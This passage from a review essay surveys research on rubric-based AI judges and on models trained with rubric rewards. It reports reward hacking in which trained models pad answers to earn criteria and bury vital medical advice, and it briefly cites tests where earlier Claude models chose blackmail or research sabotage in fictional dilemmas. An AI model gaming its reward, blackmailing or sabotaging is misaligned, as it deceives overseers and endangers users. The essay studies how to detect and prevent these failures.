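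They tried two ways of turning a rubric into a score. In the first, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one, and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. In the second method, the judge sees the answer and the whole rubric together and gives one rating from 1 to 10. This method, which resembles structured judgment by people, did best overall.

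To measure what the rubric contributed, they used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria from doctors. They trained on part of it and tested on 1,000 other conversations. All the scores here come from training with single ratings.

| What the judge saw during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
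| A rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that doctors wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a language model built from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer accounts for some of the jump from 23.9 to 35.9 percent that people often quote as the benefit of rubrics. A judge that already had a reference answer gained only 4.2 points when a model turned that answer into a rubric. The gap of 1.1 points between the last two rows is too small to show that model-written rubrics are better than doctors' rubrics.

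The test also favored rubrics, because HealthBench scores answers by rubric. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both gave the training scores and graded the results, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly, regardless of their quality. Multiple-choice science questions with known answers are a better check. On these, the relative gain from training with rubrics instead of bare ratings was up to 7 percent, compared with up to 31 percent on HealthBench. The smaller gain is more trustworthy, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the subjects differ.

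### Do weak judges gain most?

Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with four different judges. With the weakest judge, a rubric raised the trained model's score by 4.7 points, from 22.0 to 26.7 percent. The gains with two larger judges from the same family were 0.1 and 0.8 points, which fits the prediction. But the gain with GPT-4o-mini, which produced the best results of the four, was 2.6 points.

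A second study, *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), has the same mixture. The researchers had a language model propose criteria and kept revising them until they reproduced human choices between pairs of answers. The general rubric they had after 70 pairs is the closest this literature comes to a fitted rule, although the judge still reads the criteria and makes an overall decision. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge picks the better answer, the rubric added 6.5 points for Qwen3-8B, 6.7 for Qwen3-32B, and only 0.2 for the much stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Averaged over four benchmarks, the gains were 2.8, 3.8 and 2.5 points respectively, so Claude's tiny gain on RewardBench 2 was partly specific to that test.

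The prediction holds best in essay marking. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, asked five models for overall scores on 24,728 school essays, first with only the scale and then with the full rubric. With the rubric, agreement with human scores (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) rose from 0.53 to 0.60 for the model that had agreed best without it, and from 0.12 to 0.30 for the model that had agreed worst. But when the models scored separate traits, such as grammar and organization, the full descriptions lowered agreement in seven of ten comparisons. So weak judges often gain more from explicit criteria, but a longer rubric can also make a judge worse.

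### Criteria matter more than weights

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, changed the criteria and the weights separately. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy at picking the better of two answers on two tests. The first, JudgeBench, uses questions with one objectively correct answer, and the second uses people's preferences.

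| How GPT-4o judged | JudgeBench, 350 pairs | Preferences, 10,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Criteria written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Refined criteria, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Refined criteria, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Refined criteria, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Better criteria raised accuracy on JudgeBench by 27 points, and better weights added about 3. Accuracy was lower with the hastily written criteria than with no rubric. To refine the criteria, Shen and colleagues split up any that more than two of eight sample answers met, since such a criterion hardly distinguishes between answers. They also dropped criteria that favored a weak model's answers over a strong model's. This crudely checks whether meeting a criterion indicates a better answer or a worse one, and getting that direction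 right also mattered most in Dawes's experiments with random weights.

The gain from adjusting for overlap may not generalize. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and combined the verdicts in four ways, with and without the same adjustment and with and without grouping the criteria into a hierarchy. They tested each method with two judges. All eight accuracies fell between 71.3 and 73.3 percent, and neither the adjustment nor the hierarchy helped consistently. Their simplest method already weighted criteria from 1 to 5 by importance, so the experiment doesn't show how equal weights would have done. Gunjal and colleagues came closer to testing equal weights. When they stopped telling the judge which criteria were essential or optional, the trained model's score went from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. When they kept only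 the essential criteria, it fell to 34.9 percent.

A rubric that gives its criteria equal weights can still let some affect the total more than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that report how strongly they lean toward "yes" on each criterion. Suppose a judge's score on one criterion rises by 30 when an answer states the dose, which is easy to see, but its score on another rises by only 10 when the answer explains the risks clearly. If the rubric averages the two scores with equal weights, stating the dose counts three times as much as explaining the risks.

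Rescaling the criteria to even out these gaps made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B, a small judge, the share of groups of answers in exactly the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, because dividing by a small gap magnifies the noise. If the noise on both criteria in the example is 10, then after rescaling it is a third of the gap for the dose and as large as the gap for the risks. The unequal gaps had acted a little like sensible weights, giving more influence to the criteria that the judge could assess reliably.

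Compared with equal weights, importance weights from the benchmark's designers raised accuracy in four of ten settings and lowered it in four, always by less than two points. This is a poor test of importance weights, though, because the "right" order ranked answers only by how many criteria each met. Weights learned from labeled examples did better than equal weights in nine settings, by up to 5.2 points.

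How the judge's scores were converted before being added made a larger difference. Reducing each score to yes or no cut Mistral-7B's share of correct orderings from 75.3 to 31.4 percent, largely because it produced ties. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on the sum of the raw scores, its result on a writing test rose from 43.3 to 45.8 out of 100. When they capped extreme scores before adding them, it reached 52.2. Another AI model graded the test, but the difference held across three training runs. Scaling had also mattered in Goldberg's reanalysis of the bankruptcy study. The prediction about weights still holds, but it doesn't mean that any way of adding up the scores will work.

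Some criteria also affect scores more than others when the readers are human. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three readers scored 30 Korean essays on 16 criteria. The AI essays scored 18 points higher than the students' on a 100-point scale, and two formal criteria, spelling and register, accounted for 45 percent of the gap. The AI essays still scored higher under other weightings.

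### Adding up against judging the whole

Sums of criterion scores and overall verdicts are much more evenly matched with AI judges than with people, as the lens example suggests they should be. A plain sum of good criteria can beat a judge without a rubric by a wide margin, as Shen and colleagues found, but a sum of bad criteria can lose by almost as much. Qian and colleagues found that scores from criteria written from the question alone beat the model's direct verdict on three of six benchmarks. Scores from their refined criteria beat it on all six, by 1 to 10 points.

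In those comparisons, the summed scores were based on a rubric, but the overall judgments were made without one. A fairer comparison gives the same rubric to a judge who makes an overall rating. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, which did this, the single overall rating did better than the sum. One of their sample questions suggests a possible reason. A patient has dangerously acidic blood, and a standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but good practice is to give about 150 at first. An answer could calculate 780 correctly, show its steps, use all the patient's data, and recommend the full 780. It would fail the criteria on safe dosing, partial correction and the risk of overcorrecting, but it could still earn about half of the available points. A judge making an overall rating can see that the answer is dangerous and give it a 1.

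A committee could fix the sum by making safe dosing a condition for any points, much as a board considering a takeover can settle make-or-break questions first. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the sum, which used yes-or-no verdicts and weights the researchers set by hand. Given how much accuracy Fan and colleagues lost by reducing scores to yes or no, a sum of graded scores might have done better.

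Judging one criterion at a time isn't necessarily easier for a model than judging the whole. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human scores on overall ratings and on separate criteria. When GPT-4o rated how well answers followed instructions, its rank correlation with human experts was 0.54 for overall ratings, 0.46 when it checked each criterion in a separate request, and 0.17 when it checked them all in one request. In the single request, the model tended to answer "yes" to everything, which looks like a halo effect. For essays, neither overall nor per-criterion rubrics were consistently better.

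Kucia and colleagues also found more agreement on overall essay scores (0.60 at best) than on separate traits (0.32 and 0.41 at best in two collections). But the two kinds of scores came from different essays and used different scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Adding up criterion scores does help in one way, because errors on single criteria partly cancel. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports this for students' answers in economics and medicine, where totals agreed well with human totals even when scores on some criteria didn't. The human totals were also sums, so the study doesn't compare sums with overall judgment. None of these experiments directly tests the lens calculation, which would require fitting a linear model to an AI judge's own verdicts and checking both the model and the verdicts against an outcome, as Goldberg did with psychologists.

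### What the scores are checked against

Most of this evidence compares one judge with another. Huynh and colleagues and Kucia and colleagues used human ratings, Fan and colleagues counted the criteria met, and Gunjal and colleagues relied mainly on an AI judge with doctors' criteria. JudgeBench and the multiple-choice science questions are better tests because they have correct answers, but rubrics are most useful for tasks without them. Many of the judges are also old models, often GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, and stronger judges may need rubrics less.

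The percentage of ratings that match human labels can be a misleading measure of agreement. On one set of chatbot replies, Rao and Callison-Burch found that a rule that gives every reply the same ratings matched the human label 60 percent of the time. Jev and the three language models matched it between 39 and 55 percent of the time.

### Overriding an AI judge

Experts usually made risk scores less accurate when they overrode them, and there is reason to expect the same when an expert corrects an AI judge one criterion at a time. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional questions, pairs of experts and several AI judges marked the same answers on 101 tasks. Most of the AI judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.60 and 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement).

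Letting an expert override an AI judge may therefore not increase the judge's agreement with other experts. Suppose an AI judge and a first expert each give yes-or-no verdicts on 100 cases and disagree on 20. A second expert agrees with each of them on 80 cases, and all three agree on 70. On the 20 disputed cases, the second expert must then side with the first expert ten times and with the AI judge ten times. If the first expert overrode all 20 of the AI judge's disputed verdicts, the second expert would approve of half the changes, and the number of final verdicts the second expert agreed with would stay at 80.

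An expert who overrides only the most obvious mistakes could do better. But probation officers and bail judges also chose which cases to override, and most of them did worse than the score. Rao and Callison-Burch tested selective review with machines by having a cheap judge pass its least confident verdicts to a more expensive language model. When the second judge came from the vendors' cheaper range, this was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge, even with the cutoff chosen in hindsight. The second judge mostly repeated the first one's mistakes or was no more accurate. The best reason to have a human reviewer is that they may make different mistakes.

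Some of an AI judge's errors are better corrected across all its scores than one essay at a time. If a judge almost never gives essays the top two marks, a reviewer who raises scores individually will fix only the essays they review. Kucia and colleagues recommend having people mark a small sample, measuring how far the judge's scores are off, and correcting all of them. For grammar and similar traits, a very small sample was often enough to detect the error.

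Developers can score the remaining overrides, which have no outcome to check against, by showing a second expert each disputed verdict and its replacement without revealing which came from the AI judge. If the overrides were no better than coin tosses, the second expert would prefer at least 60 of 100 overrides only about 3 percent of the time.

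## What happens when an AI system is trained to score well on a rubric

A bad rubric gives wrong scores, and when it is used to train a model rather than to test a finished one, those scores change the model. Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO, which repeats five steps.

1. The model gets a prompt and writes several answers to it, often 16.
2. An AI judge reads each answer and decides whether it meets each criterion in the prompt's rubric.
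3. A formula turns the verdicts into a score, usually the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.
4. The training program compares each answer's score with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the model so that answers like the above-average ones become more likely and answers like the others less likely.

Suppose a parent tells an AI system that their baby has a fever, and the reply is scored with a rubric. The rubric gives 4 points for saying to call a doctor at once if the baby is under three months old, and 2 points each for mentioning fluids, light clothing and the danger of aspirin.

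| Answer | Criteria met | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Doctor | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| B | Fluids, clothing, aspirin | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| C | Fluids | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| D | Doctor, fluids, aspirin | 0.8 | +0.3 |

The update makes answers like B more likely and answers like A less likely, although A has the one piece of advice that could save the baby's life.

Training puts more pressure on a rubric than students do, partly because it involves far more scored answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) went through 12,519 medical prompts five times, with 16 answers per prompt each time, for a total of about a million scored answers. A student might get a few dozen essays back in a year. Longer answers also take students more time and effort, while the score doesn't penalize the model for length. Keeping the criteria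 secret would stop students from writing to them, but it gives no protection here because the model learns which answers score well from the scores alone, without being shown the rubric.

### A judge that gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using rubrics from a large machine-written collection. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps they tested the model on 300 other prompts, and a panel of three leading models applied the same rubrics to the same answers.

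The researchers took the criteria that the training judge credited at a given step but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three members reject the same four, the share is 40 percent.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39 to 65% | rose from 63 to 75% |
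| Strong | 15 to 21%, no upward trend | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

The share of rejected credits can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before, because once a model stops improving, the judge's random errors make up a larger part of its new credits. The scores are better evidence. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, the model rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, so it learned something from the weak judge but lost about a fifth of that gain. With the strong judge, it finished at 0.316. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same increase in rejected credits.

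The two judges look much more alike on fixed answers. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical experts' verdicts on answers from older models, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 out of 100 for agreement and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. Based on those figures, a developer might well choose the cheaper judge. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so some of the 15 to 21 percent may be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges.

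Mahmoud and colleagues also had a model sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36 percent of cases, the judge had credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35 percent it had credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29 percent it had accepted a related but different point. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the share of each type was nearly the same.

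Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's credit depends on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82 percent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so 70 percent of the time. In one example, the criterion required asking where the patient lived, and the answer still got credit though it only remarked that guidelines differ between regions.

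### A rubric that leaves out what to avoid

A better judge doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

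| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rubrics mostly reward adding content. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 percent went to criteria about errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of presence criteria met by the model being trained rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Its average answer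 grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for an answer with no errors, and an extra sentence has a 30 percent chance of satisfying another item worth 3 points and a 10 percent chance of containing an error. The sentence gains 0.9 points on average and loses 0.3, so adding it raises the expected score. After the first error, the 3 points for accuracy are gone, and further errors don't lower the score.

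The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but they did not tend to have a larger share of false claims (−0.01). The answers seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims. Retraining the model on rubrics that give more weight to errors and padding would test the explanation directly, but Mahmoud and colleagues leave that for later work.

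Mahmoud and colleagues did give their "rubric-free" judges criteria. They told the judges to rate the qualities in the table and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The instruction about long lists comes close to describing what was wrong with the trained model. The result was also milder on HealthBench prompts. Of the 718 prompts that produced a clear winner both with and without the rubric, the panel without a rubric preferred the original model on 57 percent. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that HealthBench's criteria are better balanced, but that can't explain the difference, because the model hadn't trained on those criteria and the judges weren't using them.

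The models were small, each setting had only one training run, and AI judges decided what counted as a good answer throughout. I trust the direction of these results more than their size.

### Is the weighted sum to blame?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested causes by experiment, with three training runs per setting. It trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it in two ways. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each prompt. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right, using separate criteria that doctors wrote and the model did not train on.

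| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, answers 42 percent shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, with conditions that cancel the credit | 36.8 | 35.0 |

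After training on the weighted sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both the doctors' criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. Changing the weights made almost no difference, as research on people would predict. Judging each answer against the whole list at once worked better than adding up the points, as it had for Gunjal and colleagues.

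The paper goes too far in concluding that the medical criteria did not cause the loss. Its evidence is that combining the same criteria differently recovered part of the loss, but even the best method recovered less than two fifths of it. A single overall score, which involves no adding up, still left the model far below where it started. Incomplete criteria could easily account for much of the remaining loss.

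The harm also depends on the subject. In creative and other writing, the same kind of training raised appropriateness by 16 points, and two judges working without a rubric preferred the trained model's work almost every time.

A developer can check the reward for problems before training starts. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the change of about 1 point from a harmless paraphrase.

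### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried a remedy similar to changing an exam every year. At each training step, the program leaves out a new random share of the criteria. It leaves out the same ones for every answer to a prompt, so the scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only some of the time.

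GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, scored answers to prompts from other collections. These are Claude's scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters).

| Subject and method | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, about half hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
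| Science, about half hidden | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In medicine, hiding 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than hiding none, probably because too little of the rubric was left. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did even worse.

The medical gains may be noise. The largest was 3 points: a 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.2 with half the criteria hidden and 23.2 with none hidden. But when Yang and colleagues repeated the run with half hidden, the model scored 23.1. They ran nearly every other setting only once. The 7-point gain in science is less likely to be noise, though nobody has repeated it.

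Rubrics often ask for the same thing in several ways. If three criteria overlap and the program hides each one separately with a probability of one half, all three are hidden only one time in eight. The rest of the time, at least one still rewards the same behavior. If the program hides similar criteria as a group, all of them are hidden half the time. Hiding them as a group scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than hiding criteria separately, though these results again come mostly from single runs.

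Stopping earlier would have helped more than either method. In science, the best version of the model trained with no criteria hidden scored ten points higher than the late-training average of the model trained with half of them hidden. Choosing the best version in hindsight inflates its score a little, but not by ten points. To know when to stop, a developer needs a signal other than the training score. Scoring with Claude cost 20 times as much as scoring with the training judge, which is affordable for a check every 20 steps.

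Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric, then compare the probability the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more the model writes as if it had the rubric even when it doesn't. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

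### Revising the rubric

A school committee can check a rubric by asking how a lazy but clever student would earn each point. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automate this check before training begins. One model writes a poor answer that gets full marks, a second confirms that the answer is bad, and a third repairs the rubric, for up to seven rounds. For example, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France would give full marks to an answer that also puts Paris in Asia. The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for the first drafts and 74.0 percent for the best earlier method.

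Models trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. They also led on every measure that adjusts for length or formatting, so padding doesn't explain their lead. Some leads were tiny, such as 42.4 against 42.2 percent on one test, and AI models did all the judging.

Other developers change the rubric while the model trains. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a system called DR Tulu adds penalties for new tricks as they appear, and StitchCUDA combines the rubric with tests of whether the model's code runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) replaces the judge with a fixed program wherever a criterion allows it.

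Fan and Yoon's method rewords vague criteria between stages of training and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model keeps missing. It also has the judge check separately for required content. New wording is kept only if it brings the judge's scores closer to a reference panel's on other answers. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research with known answers, the method raised the accuracy of three models by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points over ordinary training. But other training algorithms with a fixed judge came within 2 points of it on all three models, so most of the gain doesn't require revising the rubric, though each result comes from a single run.

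When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh model on the finished rubric, its HealthBench accuracy rose only from 8.8 to 9.0. Accuracy had reached 13.0 when they revised the rubric during training, and 10.6 with ordinary training on the original rubric. The benefit of revision seems to come from correcting the model's current mistakes, so a developer can't simply reuse the final rubric. But Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that when the rubric and the model change together, the criteria can drift away from what people wanted.

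### Training on cases that resemble the test

Narrow preparation can also spoil a safety test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the behavior of earlier Claude models, which sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer or sabotage research in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas cut the rate of bad behavior only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values cut it to about 3 percent, and nearly three times as much of that material cut it to about 1 percent.

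Training on cases that resembled the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits covering many other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes bad behavior harder to detect without making it much rarer. Training on a different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, worked as well on the original test with one twenty-eighth of the text, and produced the best results on the audits.

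Most of these experiments trained the model to imitate written examples, not to raise a rubric score, so they are evidence about preparing for a test in general. They also give a reason for hope that the rubric studies don't, because training on the advice examples improved the model's behavior in situations that looked quite different.

### Students and models compared

AI training most closely resembles the schools in that gains on the scored measure often fail to appear elsewhere. Kentucky's reading scores rose sharply on the state test but not on the federal test, and the medical models covered more criteria while giving less appropriate answers. In both cases some of the improvement was real. Students and models also both drift towards formulaic answers. Mabry complained that essays all looked alike, and late in Yang and colleagues' science training without hidden criteria, answers consisted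 largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit.

But the models sometimes ended up worse than they began, which goes beyond score inflation, whereas Kentucky's students mostly just did not improve as much as their scores suggested. Unlike schools, though, developers can undo the damage by going back to the version from step 200. Researchers studying models can also rule out explanations that complicate the school studies, such as weaker students missing the test or students trying harder when the score counts.

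Showing the medical model the rubric raised its score more than training it with the weak judge did. The panel gave the untrained model 0.25 when it saw only the question and 0.75 when it also saw the criteria, while training never took it above 0.38. The higher score partly reflects the fact that the criteria give away many of the facts an answer needs.

A judge without a rubric is only a partial substitute for the federal test. It meets the most important requirement, because the model wasn't trained to score well with it. But Kentucky's test and the federal one drew on the same framework, while a judge without a rubric may reward different qualities than the rubric does, such as brevity. If so, a gap between the judge's verdict and the rubric's reflects both inflated scores and disagreement about what makes a good answer, much like the disagreement among Diederich's readers. The choice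 of judge can also determine the result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric compared the same science answers, and one chose the original model's answers 1 percent of the time while the other chose them 90 percent of the time.

Questions with known answers come closer to an independent test. In the same study, training on medical rubrics lowered the smaller model's score on medical exam questions from 65.2 to 62.6 percent and left the larger model's at about 69. Training on science rubrics raised scores on hard science questions by 3.6 and 6.9 points. These results are much less alarming than the fall in appropriateness, but exam questions don't test whether a worried parent would find the important advice in a very long answer.

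Doctors could judge that, but neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had doctors compare answers from before and after training. It wouldn't take many comparisons. If doctors who didn't know which answer was which preferred the original in 39 of 50 pairs, about the rate Mahmoud and colleagues found with AI judges, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided less than once in 10,000 tries.
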